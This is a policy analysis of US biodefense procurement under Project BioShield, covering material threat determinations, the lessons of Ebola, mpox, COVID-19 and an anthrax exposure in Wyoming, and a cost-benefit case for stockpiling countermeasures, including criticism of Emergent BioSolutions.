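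### Emergency use authorization

A determination can also help officials use a product that the FDA has not approved. Before the FDA can authorize emergency use, the Secretary of HHS must declare that circumstances justify it. Since 2013, the Secretary has been able to base that declaration on a material threat determination, so officials no longer need a separate finding like the one on anthrax in 2008.

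The FDA must still examine the product and conclude that the agent can cause serious or life-threatening disease, that the product may be effective, that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. A determination allows the FDA to consider a product before an attack, but it is not evidence that the product works.

### Priority review vouchers

Vouchers for faster FDA review gave companies another reason to work on these agents. A company could use a voucher to cut the review of a different drug from about ten months to six, or sell the voucher, often for around $100 million. For a small company, the money from a sale could exceed a modest BioShield order, and getting a voucher didn't depend on HHS buying anything.

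Under the 2016 law, the FDA could not award new vouchers of this kind after October 1, 2023. BIO, a biotechnology trade group, reported that a Senate committee had approved an extension as part of a larger preparedness bill. Congress did not pass that bill, so the program is probably still closed to new products. Companies can still use or sell the vouchers they already have.

### The law in 2026

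The larger bill was meant to renew the 2006 preparedness law. Many of that law's provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several until September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). A December 2024 spending package included a full renewal, but Murphy reports that Congress dropped the renewal after President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope.

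Congress still had not renewed the law in late 2026. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), a November 24 press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes a new House bill. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Neal Dunn, a Republican. It changes nothing until both chambers pass it and the President signs it.

Project BioShield continues despite these lapses. The power to make determinations and buy security countermeasures has no expiry date, and the $7.1 billion authorization runs through fiscal 2028. An earlier proposal from the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health legislation, would have extended the program through fiscal 2033.

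A company that signs a ten-year contract in 2026 will probably still be working on it in 2036, eight years after the current authorization ends. Congress can appropriate money without a current authorization, so the fund would not necessarily run out. But the purpose of Project BioShield was to assure companies years in advance that they would have a buyer, and that assurance is weaker now than in 2004.

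## What later outbreaks and incidents showed about the findings

Nobody is known to have attacked the United States with any of the nine agents that the government declared material threats in September 2006. Since then there have been two very large Ebola outbreaks, a worldwide outbreak of mpox (a milder relative of smallpox), a coronavirus pandemic and a handful of anthrax exposures on Wyoming cattle ranches. Each of these events can test only some of the beliefs behind a purchase, so none of them alone proves that the government was right or wrong to prepare.

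Those beliefs amount to three separate claims:

- The agent is dangerous enough to do grave harm to the American population.
- An adversary will use it.
- Preparation will help, because a medicine ordered in advance will be ready, reach people in time and work.

In a material threat determination, the Secretary of Homeland Security asserts only that an agent is dangerous, so neither years without an attack nor a failed drug proves the determination wrong. It would be wrong if the agent could not do what DHS assumed in its scenario, for example because it dies within minutes in open air. Investigators can learn from a natural outbreak how deadly a disease is and how it passes between people, but they can learn little about what would happen if someone sprayed the agent over a city.

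### Ebola in 2014

Secretary Michael Chertoff determined on September 22, 2006 that the Ebola virus presented a material threat. Eight years later, an epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people and showed that the virus could do enormous harm where hospitals were weak. In the United States, doctors treated 11 patients, two of whom died. Only two people, both nurses in Dallas, are known to have caught the virus in the country. The epidemic therefore gave much less support to the idea that Ebola could threaten the American population, at least when individual travelers brought it in.

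In *Ebola in West Africa*, his September testimony as BARDA's director, Robinson (2014) cited DHS's 2006 determination on Ebola and then repeated the CDC's view that Ebola was not "a significant public health threat to the United States." Officials seem to have seen no contradiction. Both statements can be true, because the CDC was describing the natural epidemic and DHS had studied a deliberate attack.

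The Defense Department wanted to use its own Ebola test, which the FDA had not approved. According to HHS's *Declaration Regarding Emergency Use of In Vitro Diagnostics for Detection of Ebola* (2014), Secretary Sylvia Burwell relied on Chertoff's material threat determination on August 4 to declare that circumstances justified the emergency use of such tests. The FDA then authorized the department's test (FDA 2014). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *FDA Authorizes Sixth Device to Help in Fight* that the FDA had authorized six tests within a few months. The report mistakenly dated the material threat determination to August 2014.

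Burwell could have used a different legal basis, such as a finding that a public health emergency affected national security or had significant potential to do so. That would have been awkward while the CDC was reassuring the public. With the 2006 finding, she could act without making a new statement about the danger to Americans.

Her declaration covered only tests, and medicines were much further behind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), published seven weeks before the declaration, had warned that the government still lacked countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most threatening. Robinson told senators that several Ebola products had only just become ready to move from early to advanced development.

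Robinson (2014), in *Examining Medical Product Development in the Wake of the Ebola Epidemic*, told a House subcommittee in November that some manufacturers could make only a handful of doses at a time but needed to make millions. Several patients had received the antibody drug ZMapp through an FDA procedure for experimental drugs, which did not depend on the determination.

| Product | Position in November 2014 | Later result |
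|---|---|---|
| ZMapp, an antibody drug | Company making doses for the first trials | Never approved |
| NewLink Genetics' vaccine | Moving from small batches to commercial scale | FDA approval in 2019, as Ervebo |
| Regeneron's antibody drug | Rapid development under way | FDA approval in 2020, as Inmazeb |
| Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | BARDA seeking money to expand production | European approval in 2020, combined with a Bavarian Nordic vaccine |

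The Ebola vaccine that became Ervebo had protected monkeys by 2005, a year before the determination. In 2014 there was still no proven way to get it to patients. A 2015 trial in Guinea found that it worked very well, but by then the West African epidemic was fading.

The drugs eventually proved useful too. In a trial in eastern Congo in 2018 and 2019, about half of the patients who received ZMapp died, compared with about a third of those who received Inmazeb or another antibody drug, Ebanga. Preparing for Ebola was therefore worth trying on medical grounds, but the 2006 determination did not produce an approved medicine in time for the epidemic.

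### Ebola in 2026

In May 2026 health officials declared an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a province in northeastern Congo. By November 26 the country had 12,021 confirmed cases and 5,904 deaths, according to Reuters' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. This was the second-largest Ebola outbreak, after the West African epidemic.

The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the Zaire virus behind the 2014 epidemic. WTOP News' *What to know about the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola* (2026) reports that a CDC team identified it in 2007, the year after Chertoff's finding. Yet the finding still seems to cover Bundibugyo in practice. In July 2026 the FDA relied on it to authorize a rapid test for specimens that might contain any virus of the Ebola group. The agency had also relied on the finding for a test during an earlier Congolese outbreak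 (FDA, 2019).

The medicines covered fewer viruses than the finding did. The vaccine and two drugs that BARDA had helped bring to approval were for the Zaire virus, and ASPR confirmed that nothing was approved specifically for Bundibugyo. The test doctors routinely used in Ebola outbreaks could not detect Bundibugyo, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*.

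A Bundibugyo vaccine based on the same technology as Ervebo had improved survival in monkeys in a 2023 study, according to Reuters' *What Ebola vaccines and treatments are under development*. But nobody had doses ready for a human trial, and the World Health Organization (WHO) expected it to take seven to nine months to get them ready. In June, ASPR (2026) described BARDA's call for proposals for this kind of vaccine, which came after the outbreak had started. The delay closely resembles the one in 2014, when researchers also had a vaccine that worked in monkeys but too little of it to use.

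BARDA did have one promising drug, MBP134, an antibody treatment it had supported mainly as protection against Sudan virus, another member of the group. Laboratory results suggested that the drug might also work against Bundibugyo, and it had passed a first safety trial in people. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the government had not disclosed how many doses it held or whether it would share them with the affected countries. By late June, ASPR was supporting the transfer of doses to Congo and Uganda, and to Oxford University for a randomized trial.

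Vaccines took longer. In July, Oxford began testing one for safety in 50 healthy adults, and the vaccine's Indian manufacturer had already made about 620,000 doses in case it worked. On November 4, expert groups recommended adding two Bundibugyo vaccines to a trial in Congo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reported on November 30 that the Oxford vaccine had entered the trial. That was fast for a new vaccine, but more than 12,000 people had already caught the disease.

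An approved vaccine might have made a large difference. When the Zaire virus spread through the same part of Congo from 2018 to 2020, health workers gave Ervebo to about 300,000 people, and the outbreak ended with about 3,500 cases. The comparison is loose because officials detected the 2026 outbreak late and conflict slowed the response. Only 15% of new patients in November were already known to health workers, who cannot vaccinate the contacts of patients they have not found. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) adds that 452 of the 720 deaths over three recent weeks occurred outside treatment centers.

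### Mpox in 2022

Mpox spread rapidly in many countries from May 2022, mainly through sexual contact between men. The United States recorded more than 30,000 cases and a few dozen deaths. The smallpox determination did not cover the mpox virus. But the two viruses are closely related, and the government had bought a smallpox vaccine and a smallpox drug that might work against both.

The vaccine used against mpox was Jynneos, the safer smallpox vaccine that HHS had ordered from Bavarian Nordic in 2007. The FDA had approved it for both diseases. About four in ten American mpox patients had HIV, which can weaken the immune system, so buying a safer vaccine turned out to be wise. The stockpile held plenty of the older smallpox vaccine, but officials hardly used it because of its side effects.

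When the 2022 mpox outbreak began, the Strategic National Stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses of the Jynneos vaccine, enough for 1,200 people. It had once held about 20 million doses, but they had expired. The government had planned to replace them with a freeze-dried version that would last longer, and it had large amounts of unbottled vaccine in Denmark. Nearly 800,000 finished doses were also there, but they could not be shipped until the FDA had inspected a new filling plant.

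In August the FDA allowed health workers to inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin, so that one vial could vaccinate up to five people. Americans eventually received about 1.2 million doses. Later studies of patients' records estimated that two doses prevented roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of cases. These studies were not randomized, and people who seek a vaccine may differ from those who don't, but they consistently found lower risk among vaccinated people.

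The vaccine's effect on the outbreak as a whole is less clear. New cases peaked in August, when many people at high risk had received one dose or none. Immunity from infection and changes in sexual behavior probably caused much of the early decline.

The stockpile held about 1.7 million courses of the antiviral drug tecovirimat, far more than anyone needed, but the trial results were disappointing. In a trial of 597 patients in Congo, reported in 2024, the drug did not heal skin sores significantly faster than a placebo. Later that year, an international trial in patients with a milder strain stopped enrolling after an interim analysis also found no benefit.

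This matters for smallpox because the FDA approved tecovirimat under its Animal Rule, which allows approval on animal evidence when deliberately infecting people would be unethical and field trials are not feasible. The drug had saved monkeys infected with the mpox virus itself. However, the monkeys received lethal doses of the virus and were treated early, while many human patients started the drug later and would have recovered anyway. Tecovirimat might still save lives in smallpox, which killed about three in ten patients, but a buyer should have less confidence in it than when the FDA approved it in 2018.

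Mpox therefore provided mixed evidence on whether preparation helps, and almost none about the danger of smallpox or anyone's plans to use it.

### COVID-19

When the COVID-19 virus appeared at the end of 2019, no determination covered it. DHS could hardly have named a virus that nobody had discovered, but deadly outbreaks of other coronaviruses in 2003 and 2012 had already shown that this family of viruses was dangerous.

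The government acted without a determination. On February 4, 2020, the HHS Secretary used his own power to find that a public health emergency existed, which made possible the emergency use of tests and, later, vaccines. In March Congress passed three emergency spending laws. The third, the CARES Act, gave HHS about $27 billion for medical products, supplies and related work, several times what Congress had set aside for the first ten years of Project BioShield. HHS and the Defense Department then ran the vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed.

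Some of the contracts closely resembled the original BioShield guarantee. In July 2020 the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and the company delivered it. But officials made this promise during a pandemic, when Congress was willing to spend heavily. The FDA authorized the vaccine in December, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

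DHS apparently made a determination later. When the FDA approved the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19 in October 2020, it awarded the manufacturer a voucher that the law reserves for products against material threats. By then the finding added little to the response, but it suggests that DHS was willing to apply the law to a naturally spreading virus once the harm was obvious.

*The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, a 2018 report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warned against relying on lists of known agents. It argued that these lists drew heavily on old weapons programs and recent outbreaks, and could discourage people from thinking about other dangers. It recommended focusing more on the traits that let a microbe cause a pandemic, such as spread through the air before symptoms appear. COVID-19 later fit that warning, since it could spread this way. WHO had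 taken another approach in 2018 by adding "Disease X", an unknown future disease, to its research priorities.

The criticism is strong, but work on listed agents such as Ebola did help against COVID-19. Researchers had tested remdesivir against Ebola, where it performed poorly, before a trial found that it shortened recovery from COVID-19 from about 15 days to 10. Johnson & Johnson built its COVID-19 vaccine on the same technology as its Ebola vaccine. Money spent on one threat can therefore help against another, though nobody could have promised this in advance.

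### Anthrax in Wyoming

The clearest recent test of anthrax preparations was an outbreak among cattle in Wyoming in August 2024, described in *Cyfendus for Postexposure Prophylaxis after Inhalation Anthrax Exposures in Wyoming* (Tillman, Waranius and colleagues, 2026). It may have exposed 13 people. Eleven of them were present when someone cut open dead animals to examine them, which can throw droplets of blood and tissue into the air. Ten might have inhaled the bacterium, and the other three had only skin contact.

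Health officials recommended preventive treatment for the ten and for one of the others, who was still within the period when illness might begin. All 11 started doxycycline within five days of exposure and finished the course. Six of the ten who might have inhaled anthrax also received Cyfendus, the newer anthrax vaccine, and the other four declined it. Nobody developed a confirmed case of anthrax.

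Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which makes the vaccine, cited the study as further support for maintaining preparedness. The study gives very little evidence that the vaccine worked. The four people who declined it also stayed well, everyone at risk took antibiotics, and laboratory tests on the people sampled found no sign of infection. Even with no cases among six vaccinated people, the true risk of illness could be as high as about 39% at the 95% confidence limit. Tillman and colleagues concluded only that the treatment "might have helped."

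The reasons people gave for refusing are more useful to planners. Some worried about side effects or the lack of safety data for their age group. Others saw no point in a vaccine if they still had to take antibiotics for 60 days.

That objection made sense in Wyoming but may not after an attack. Inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, so the vaccine is most useful when people stop their antibiotics too soon. In one experiment, four of nine macaques survived with 14 days of antibiotics alone, while all ten that also received an older anthrax vaccine survived.

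People often stop taking antibiotics too soon after possible anthrax exposure. In *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002) surveyed workers at a contaminated mail facility within about three weeks of the first treatment. Of the 94 who had obtained antibiotics, 68 had started them and 21 of those had stopped, so only half of the 94 were still taking them. A vaccine could help such a group much more than it could help 11 ranch workers and veterinarians who finished all their antibiotics.

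The main evidence for using anthrax vaccines after exposure still comes from animal studies, under the Animal Rule. According to *Current Status and Trends in Prophylaxis and Management of Anthrax Disease*, BioThrax, the older vaccine, was the first vaccine approved for any use under that rule. Researchers first showed that adding it to antibiotics saved more rabbits than antibiotics alone. They then used rabbits and monkeys to find a protective level of antibodies, and checked that vaccinated people could reach that level by the time their antibiotics ran out. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the antibody level that protected the animals also protects people.

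A direct test of the anthrax vaccine Cyfendus would require a mass exposure. Syfrah, a website that copies clinical trial records, lists a planned field study that would count anthrax cases among vaccinated people at least 12 months after officials had contained such an exposure.

### Twenty years without an attack

None of these cases is evidence that an adversary will use a listed agent, because all of them occurred naturally. They also did not test the parts of a response that only an attack would strain, such as giving medicine to half a million people in two days without knowing where the attacker will strike next.

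The long quiet period since September 2006 is weak evidence about adversaries. If the yearly chance of an attack with a given agent is 1 in 50, the chance of seeing no attack in 20 years is about 67%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 5,000, it is 99.6%. Twenty quiet years are therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower estimate, which should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk from a single agent.

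The record is more informative about the nine agents together. If an attack with each agent had an independent 1 in 50 chance every year, the chance of 20 years without any such attack would be only about 3%. Attacks with all nine were therefore probably not that likely, though attacks with one or two might have been.

The stockpile itself may have discouraged smallpox and anthrax attacks, as defenders of the program could argue. This is much harder to believe for plague or Ebola in the early years, when BioShield had bought nothing against either. People who sent poison to American officials after 2001 generally chose ricin, which was not among the agents with determinations in 2011. Those attacks were small, however, and are weak evidence of what a group that wants to kill thousands would choose.

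The nearest thing to a recent attack with a listed agent is an allegation from the war in Ukraine. Emergent BioSolutions repeated reports that Ukraine had accused Russian forces of deliberately leaving anthrax-infected carcasses near important water sources. The company has a commercial interest in such reports, and nobody has publicly verified the accusation. If it is true, a state was willing to use anthrax in wartime, but the method was crude and very different from releasing a cloud of spores over an American city.

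## Whether buying protection before an attack is justified

The United States has spent billions of dollars on medicines for attacks that have not happened. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. An attack could kill a very large number of people.
2. A new countermeasure takes years to develop, but patients would need it within days.
3. Companies will not develop it unless the government promises to buy it.
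4. Officials choose the right agents often enough.
5. The cost is proportionate to the harm that the purchase would probably prevent.

Buying protection before an attack can be justified for one product but not another, so each purchase needs its own justification. Someone who accepts that anthrax is deadly, for example, can still object to a particular order of anthrax vaccine.

### How much harm an attack could do

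Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, is a prominent critic of official claims about bioterrorism. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a study for the Army War College, he argued that the danger had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade.

His main complaint was that officials credited terrorists with the abilities of states. Aum Shinrikyo had failed with biological weapons. Al-Qaida had worked on them for several years in Afghanistan but apparently never obtained a dangerous germ or began laboratory work. American and British weapons scientists had tried for years to spread plague through the air and failed, yet several government exercises began with terrorists having already spread it that way.

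Leitenberg also objected to the transmission rates in these exercises. In Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, each patient infected ten others, although he put the historical average at three. A plague exercise apparently also used ten, compared with an average of one. Players could do very little to contain an outbreak at those rates. A scenario made for training is a poor basis for deciding what to buy, though organizers can fairly defend the high rates as a way to strain participants.

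Some influential people took the opposite view. In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, called biological threats the greatest existential danger in the world and said an attack within ten years was "inevitable". According to Issues in Science and Technology, he wanted a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project. Tara O'Toole, who then led a biosecurity center in Pittsburgh and later ran the DHS science and technology directorate, called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Bain and Cirincione (2006), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, sided with Leitenberg against her.

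The specialist Gerald Epstein made a more careful case for buying protection early in testimony to Congress in 2005. He argued that what terrorists could do that year mattered less than what they would be able to do by the time the defenses were ready, because biotechnology was spreading quickly. Leitenberg replied that terrorists could take much longer than several years to gain those abilities.

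Leitenberg has been right so far about the timing of the threat, but Epstein correctly predicted its direction. In 2017, for example, Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. They were experts in a university laboratory, so this is not evidence that a terrorist group could do the same.

The anthrax letters complicate Leitenberg's argument. He set them aside because the sender was unknown, and said their meaning would change entirely if the sender had drawn on the US biodefense program. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefense scientist, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the letters are weak evidence about ordinary terrorist groups, but one trained person with access to a laboratory may be dangerous enough to justify buying protection.

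Leitenberg's evidence is mostly about how likely a large attack is, but the premise is only that one could do great harm. His own estimate supports that premise. He estimated that a large release of anthrax over a city could kill anywhere from nobody to 95,000 people, depending on the quality of the material, the weather and the method. The top of that range is high enough to justify concern, but such a wide range makes it hard to decide how much to spend.

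He also thought exaggeration was itself dangerous. By his account, al-Qaida's leaders became interested in biological weapons partly because American officials kept saying in 1996 and 1997 that they were easy to make. That is a reason for officials to be careful about how they announce a threat. A material threat determination probably does less damage than a speech, because officials can name an agent in it without calling an attack easy, and most of the agents on the list were already well known as weapons.

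### Years to develop, days to treat

The premise about timing is true of a new vaccine or antiviral drug. It applies best to viruses, toxins and drug-resistant bacteria, and less well to many other bacterial diseases. Where ordinary antibiotics work, as they did in 2001, the government may need only a larger supply and a plan for handing them out.

Medicine bought in advance can also reach patients late. GAO reported in 2024 that during COVID-19 and mpox, states and other jurisdictions were unsure how to request supplies from the stockpile and whom to ask, which caused delays. Some tribal officials lacked the facilities to receive and store what they were sent. Better distribution could fix these problems and usually costs less than developing a drug, but until it improves, each stockpiled dose is worth less than its price suggests.

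### The missing market

Project BioShield's early years support the claim that companies need a government buyer, but also show that a buyer may not be enough. Congress had expected HHS to commit an average of $560 million a year, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2011 that the actual average was about $300 million. HHS mainly lacked products that were close enough to completion to buy.

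Many members of Congress let BARDA pay for development because they thought the problem was the "valley of death", the stage at which promising research runs out of money before it becomes a product. Critics said entrepreneurs were better suited to this role than officials, and wanted the government to describe the product it needed and leave the rest to industry. This is often good advice, but Congress had tried something very similar in 2004 and found that it did not attract enough companies.

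Another problem is that few companies will enter a market with one buyer, so the government may end up with a single supplier. Because that company then depends on federal orders to survive, and officials depend on it for a product they have called essential, both have a reason to continue the orders whether or not the country needs more doses.

### Choosing the right agents

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, recommended in 2003 that officials plan for four attacks: anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin in cold drinks, and foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. The three that threaten people directly were all among the first four material threat determinations. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because experts who study the same old weapons programs will tend to name the same agents. Those programs developed weapons for armies, and other attackers may prefer something simpler,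 as the people who mailed ricin did.

The purchases can be worthwhile even if officials do not predict the next attack correctly, just as a family was not wrong to buy fire insurance if its house floods instead. Some products also help against diseases that nobody had listed as threats, as the smallpox vaccine did against mpox, but officials cannot rely on that.

### The break-even calculation

Some invented numbers can illustrate the premise about cost. Suppose a drug against one agent costs $500 million, including storage and replacement for ten years, and would prevent 20,000 deaths if an attack came during that time. Federal agencies use values in the range of $10 million per prevented death when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. At $10 million per death, the drug's benefit is $200 billion if there is an attack and nothing if there isn't.

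Break-even probability = cost ÷ (deaths averted × value of averting one death)

= $500 million ÷ (20,000 × $10 million) = 0.25%

The purchase is worth the money if the chance of such an attack over the decade is more than 0.25%, or 1 in 400. In the earlier example, the chance over ten years was about 18% for Agent A and 0.2% for Agent B. A drug on these terms would be well worth buying for Agent A but just short of being worth buying for Agent B.

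The answer changes quickly if the drug prevents fewer deaths:

| Situation | Deaths averted | Break-even chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20,000 | 0.25% |
| Half of the benefit is lost because doses arrive late | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| The attack is a tenth of the size | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| The attack is a tenth of the size and half of the benefit is lost | 1,000 | 5% |
| The attack is as small as the 2001 letters | 5 | None is high enough |

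In the last row, the drug would cost $500 million and save lives valued at $50 million, so its cost would exceed its benefit even if the attack were certain.

If the drug is not ready until halfway through the decade, it can help in only about half of the possible attacks, so the break-even chance doubles to 0.5%. It doubles again, to 1%, if the drug also has a 50% chance of failing and the government spends the same money whether or not it works. BioShield's payment terms make a total loss unlikely, but not impossible.

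The same method can be used to calculate what choosing the right agents "often enough" requires. Ten such purchases would cost $5 billion, so the combined chance of an attack with one of the ten agents would have to exceed 2.5% to justify them. If half of all attackers would choose other agents, the chance of an attack on this scale with any agent would have to exceed 5%.

This calculation is easy to abuse because the possible death toll is so large that almost any purchase looks worthwhile if the probability of an attack is even slightly above zero. An advocate who assumes ten times as many deaths needs only a tenth of the probability to justify the same purchase. Leitenberg's criticism of the infection rates in the exercises is therefore more useful to a buyer than his criticism of the speeches. The probability used must also be that of an attack of the assumed size.

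### Why the quiet years settle so little

Twenty years without an attack is too little evidence to tell a purchase that just breaks even from one that is pure waste. If the chance of an attack were 0.25% per decade, two decades without one would still be about 99.5% likely.

The years without an attack count much more heavily against people who said one was almost certain. If the chance of an attack had been 90% in each decade, the probability of two decades without one would have been only 1%. Frist's forecast looks poor on this evidence. But the absence of an attack does not show that preparation deterred attackers, because perhaps nobody seriously planned one.

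Protection can be worth buying even if an attack is very unlikely. Gottron and Shea observed that experts who think the threat is low usually conclude that the government has done too much, while those who think it is high want more. But a skeptic who puts the chance of the attack in the example at 1% over a decade should still support the purchase, because 1% is four times the break-even figure.

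### What else the money could buy

A purchase can pass the break-even test and still be a bad use of money if something else would save more lives. Leitenberg (2006), in *Bioterrorism, hyped*, estimated that the United States had spent at least $33 billion on bioterrorism since 2002. He argued that it was preparing for "the wrong contingency" and thought pandemic influenza was the greater danger. His 2005 study noted that even ordinary influenza had killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year between 1977 and 1999. The Scientists Working Group on Biological and Chemical Weapons similarly argued in 2010 that policy should cover the full range of infectious diseases.

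COVID-19 largely supported this criticism, though the virus was not influenza. It killed more than a million Americans, and demand for critical supplies quickly exceeded what the stockpile held. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, HHS had committed nearly $5 billion from its regular budgets to medicines for the stockpile, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. In 2020 and 2021, it committed another $6.1 billion in COVID-19 relief money to supplies for the stockpile, mainly ventilators and protective equipment. Before the pandemic, the stockpile held no testing supplies.

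But the comparison should rest on how many deaths the next $500 million would prevent, rather than how many people a disease kills. Suppose that spending it on influenza vaccination would reliably prevent 500 deaths over ten years. The drug in the example would match that only if the chance of an attack were 2.5%, because 2.5% of 20,000 is 500. That is ten times the threshold when the alternative is ignored. If extra vaccination prevented only 50 deaths, perhaps because most willing people were already vaccinated, the threshold would return to 0.25%.

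HHS is supposed to make such comparisons in its annual reviews of the stockpile. According to GAO, HHS did not complete reviews to guide purchases for fiscal years 2020 to 2022 because it was reorganizing PHEMCE. Officials relied instead on older reviews and their own discretion. HHS later completed the reviews for 2023 and 2024, but they did not meet most of the legal requirements Congress added in 2019.

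GAO also found that the stockpile contained most of the recommended types of medicine but often not enough of them. HHS officials blamed limited budgets, which is plausible, since regular funding for the stockpile ranged from $522 million to $845 million a year over the decade to 2022. But when money is short, a large order for one threat leaves less for the others. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation that it manage the risks from these gaps.

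Developing countermeasures may also carry a less obvious risk, which is that the research could make an attack easier. Leitenberg described a federal grant for research on a treatment for botulinum toxin, whose recipients planned to make a more stable form of the toxin to study. Instability had been one reason the toxin made a poor weapon. Such research may still be worthwhile, but a full assessment would include this risk.

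### Anthrax vaccine and its supplier

A large share of the money has gone to anthrax countermeasures from the beginning. By March 2011 HHS had committed about $1.16 billion to them through BioShield, or 55% of the program's $2.12 billion in commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service. That included $691 million for Emergent BioSolutions' older vaccine, and HHS had ordered another $405 million worth with money from outside BioShield. In late 2016 federal agencies pledged up to $1.1 billion more for Emergent's anthrax vaccines (Fitzhugh 2016, *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B for Emergent Biosolutions' anthrax vaccine*).

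Spending a large share on anthrax does not prove improper influence, because anthrax is the one listed agent that someone has used to kill Americans in recent decades, and its spores are unusually durable. But the *New York Times* concluded in a March 2021 investigation that the financial interests of a few biotechnology companies, including Emergent, had largely driven decisions about the stockpile's budget. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (2021) reports that the newspaper examined more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 60 people.

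The investigation found that, over the previous decade, Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about half a billion dollars. Proposals to buy masks and other pandemic supplies had repeatedly lost out. The White House announced an audit of the stockpile. It also dropped plans for a meeting at one of the company's plants, according to *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021).

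Emergent has answered such criticism by saying that it invested in protection against rare threats when few other companies would. That is true, and Project BioShield was supposed to encourage such investment. The company also had little to sell to anyone except governments, so it could hardly avoid lobbying them.

But Emergent's lobbying went beyond explaining its product. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine*, a summary of a 2007 newspaper investigation, describes a campaign against VaxGen, whose rival vaccine would have replaced Emergent's. Emergent's lobbyists argued that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver, which turned out to be correct. They also suggested that Emergent might stop making its own vaccine if the government did not buy a supply for civilians. Emergent was the only licensed supplier, so officials could not easily dismiss that possibility.

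*Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by Democratic staff of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reported that Robert Kadlec had received at least $360,000 in consulting fees from Emergent before he joined HHS. He then led the preparedness office, which awarded the company large contracts. The payments make it harder to trust the office's decisions, especially since the reasoning behind the stockpile's contents is partly secret, but they do not prove that he favored Emergent.

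In its 2022 audit, GAO examined how HHS chose products, what it spent and whether the stock matched the recommendations. GAO did not set out to investigate lobbying, so the audit does not settle the matter. Its findings are consistent with the newspaper's account of where the money went, and a supplier's influence could have mattered more because annual reviews were missing.

Some of the waste occurred because two federal departments did not share their vaccine. In 2007, GAO found that more than 520,000 doses of anthrax vaccine, worth $12 million, had expired in the stockpile while the Defense Department was buying the same vaccine for its troops, according to HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports*. Sharing would let soldiers use older doses before they expired, and GAO estimated that without it the two departments could waste $100 million a year.

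There is still a good case for keeping some anthrax vaccine, because people often stop taking their antibiotics early and some strains resist them. Spending nearly half of a tight budget on it is much harder to justify. Antibiotics provide most of the protection in the first days after exposure, so each additional vaccine order helps only by preventing deaths that antibiotics and the existing doses would not. HHS should have to estimate how many deaths that is before it renews a large contract.

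### Alternatives to buying agent by agent

By the same break-even calculation, a broad-spectrum drug can be worth buying when specialized drugs are not. If one $500 million drug worked against five agents, each with a 0.1% chance of being used over the decade, the combined chance would be about 0.5%, twice the break-even figure. Five separate drugs that cost $500 million each would all fall short of break-even. The broad drug would also fall short if it prevented fewer than half as many deaths as a specialized one.

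The government is paying for some of this work, including BARDA's 2026 contract for the antibiotic cefiderocol. The research is much less advanced for viruses. ASPR (2026) announced on August 26 that BARDA had raised its prize fund for broad-spectrum antivirals to $150 million and chosen nine early winners, who will receive $2.5 million each.

The winning teams are working on two families of viruses that include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya. The FDA has approved no broad-spectrum antiviral for any of these. None of the four had a material threat determination in June 2011, which suggests that BARDA is looking beyond the agents that had determinations then. But the teams are still searching for promising compounds, and most compounds at that stage never become medicines.

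Another approach is to pay for a factory in advance and decide later what it should make. The government tried this with Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore. In May 2020 HHS awarded the company a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve space for making COVID-19 vaccines. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the government paid about $27 million a month in reservation fees, whether or not the plant made anything. Inspectors warned of mold, poor disinfection and inadequate training. Contamination then ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and the FDA halted production in April 2021.

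Emergent BioSolutions denied knowingly misleading the FDA and said that rigorous testing had caught the faulty batch found that March. The company had told the FDA that the plant was operating at full capacity for the first time. The most useful lesson for future contracts is probably that a reserve plant needs regular production to keep its staff in practice, because an idle factory with an inexperienced workforce is not ready for an emergency.

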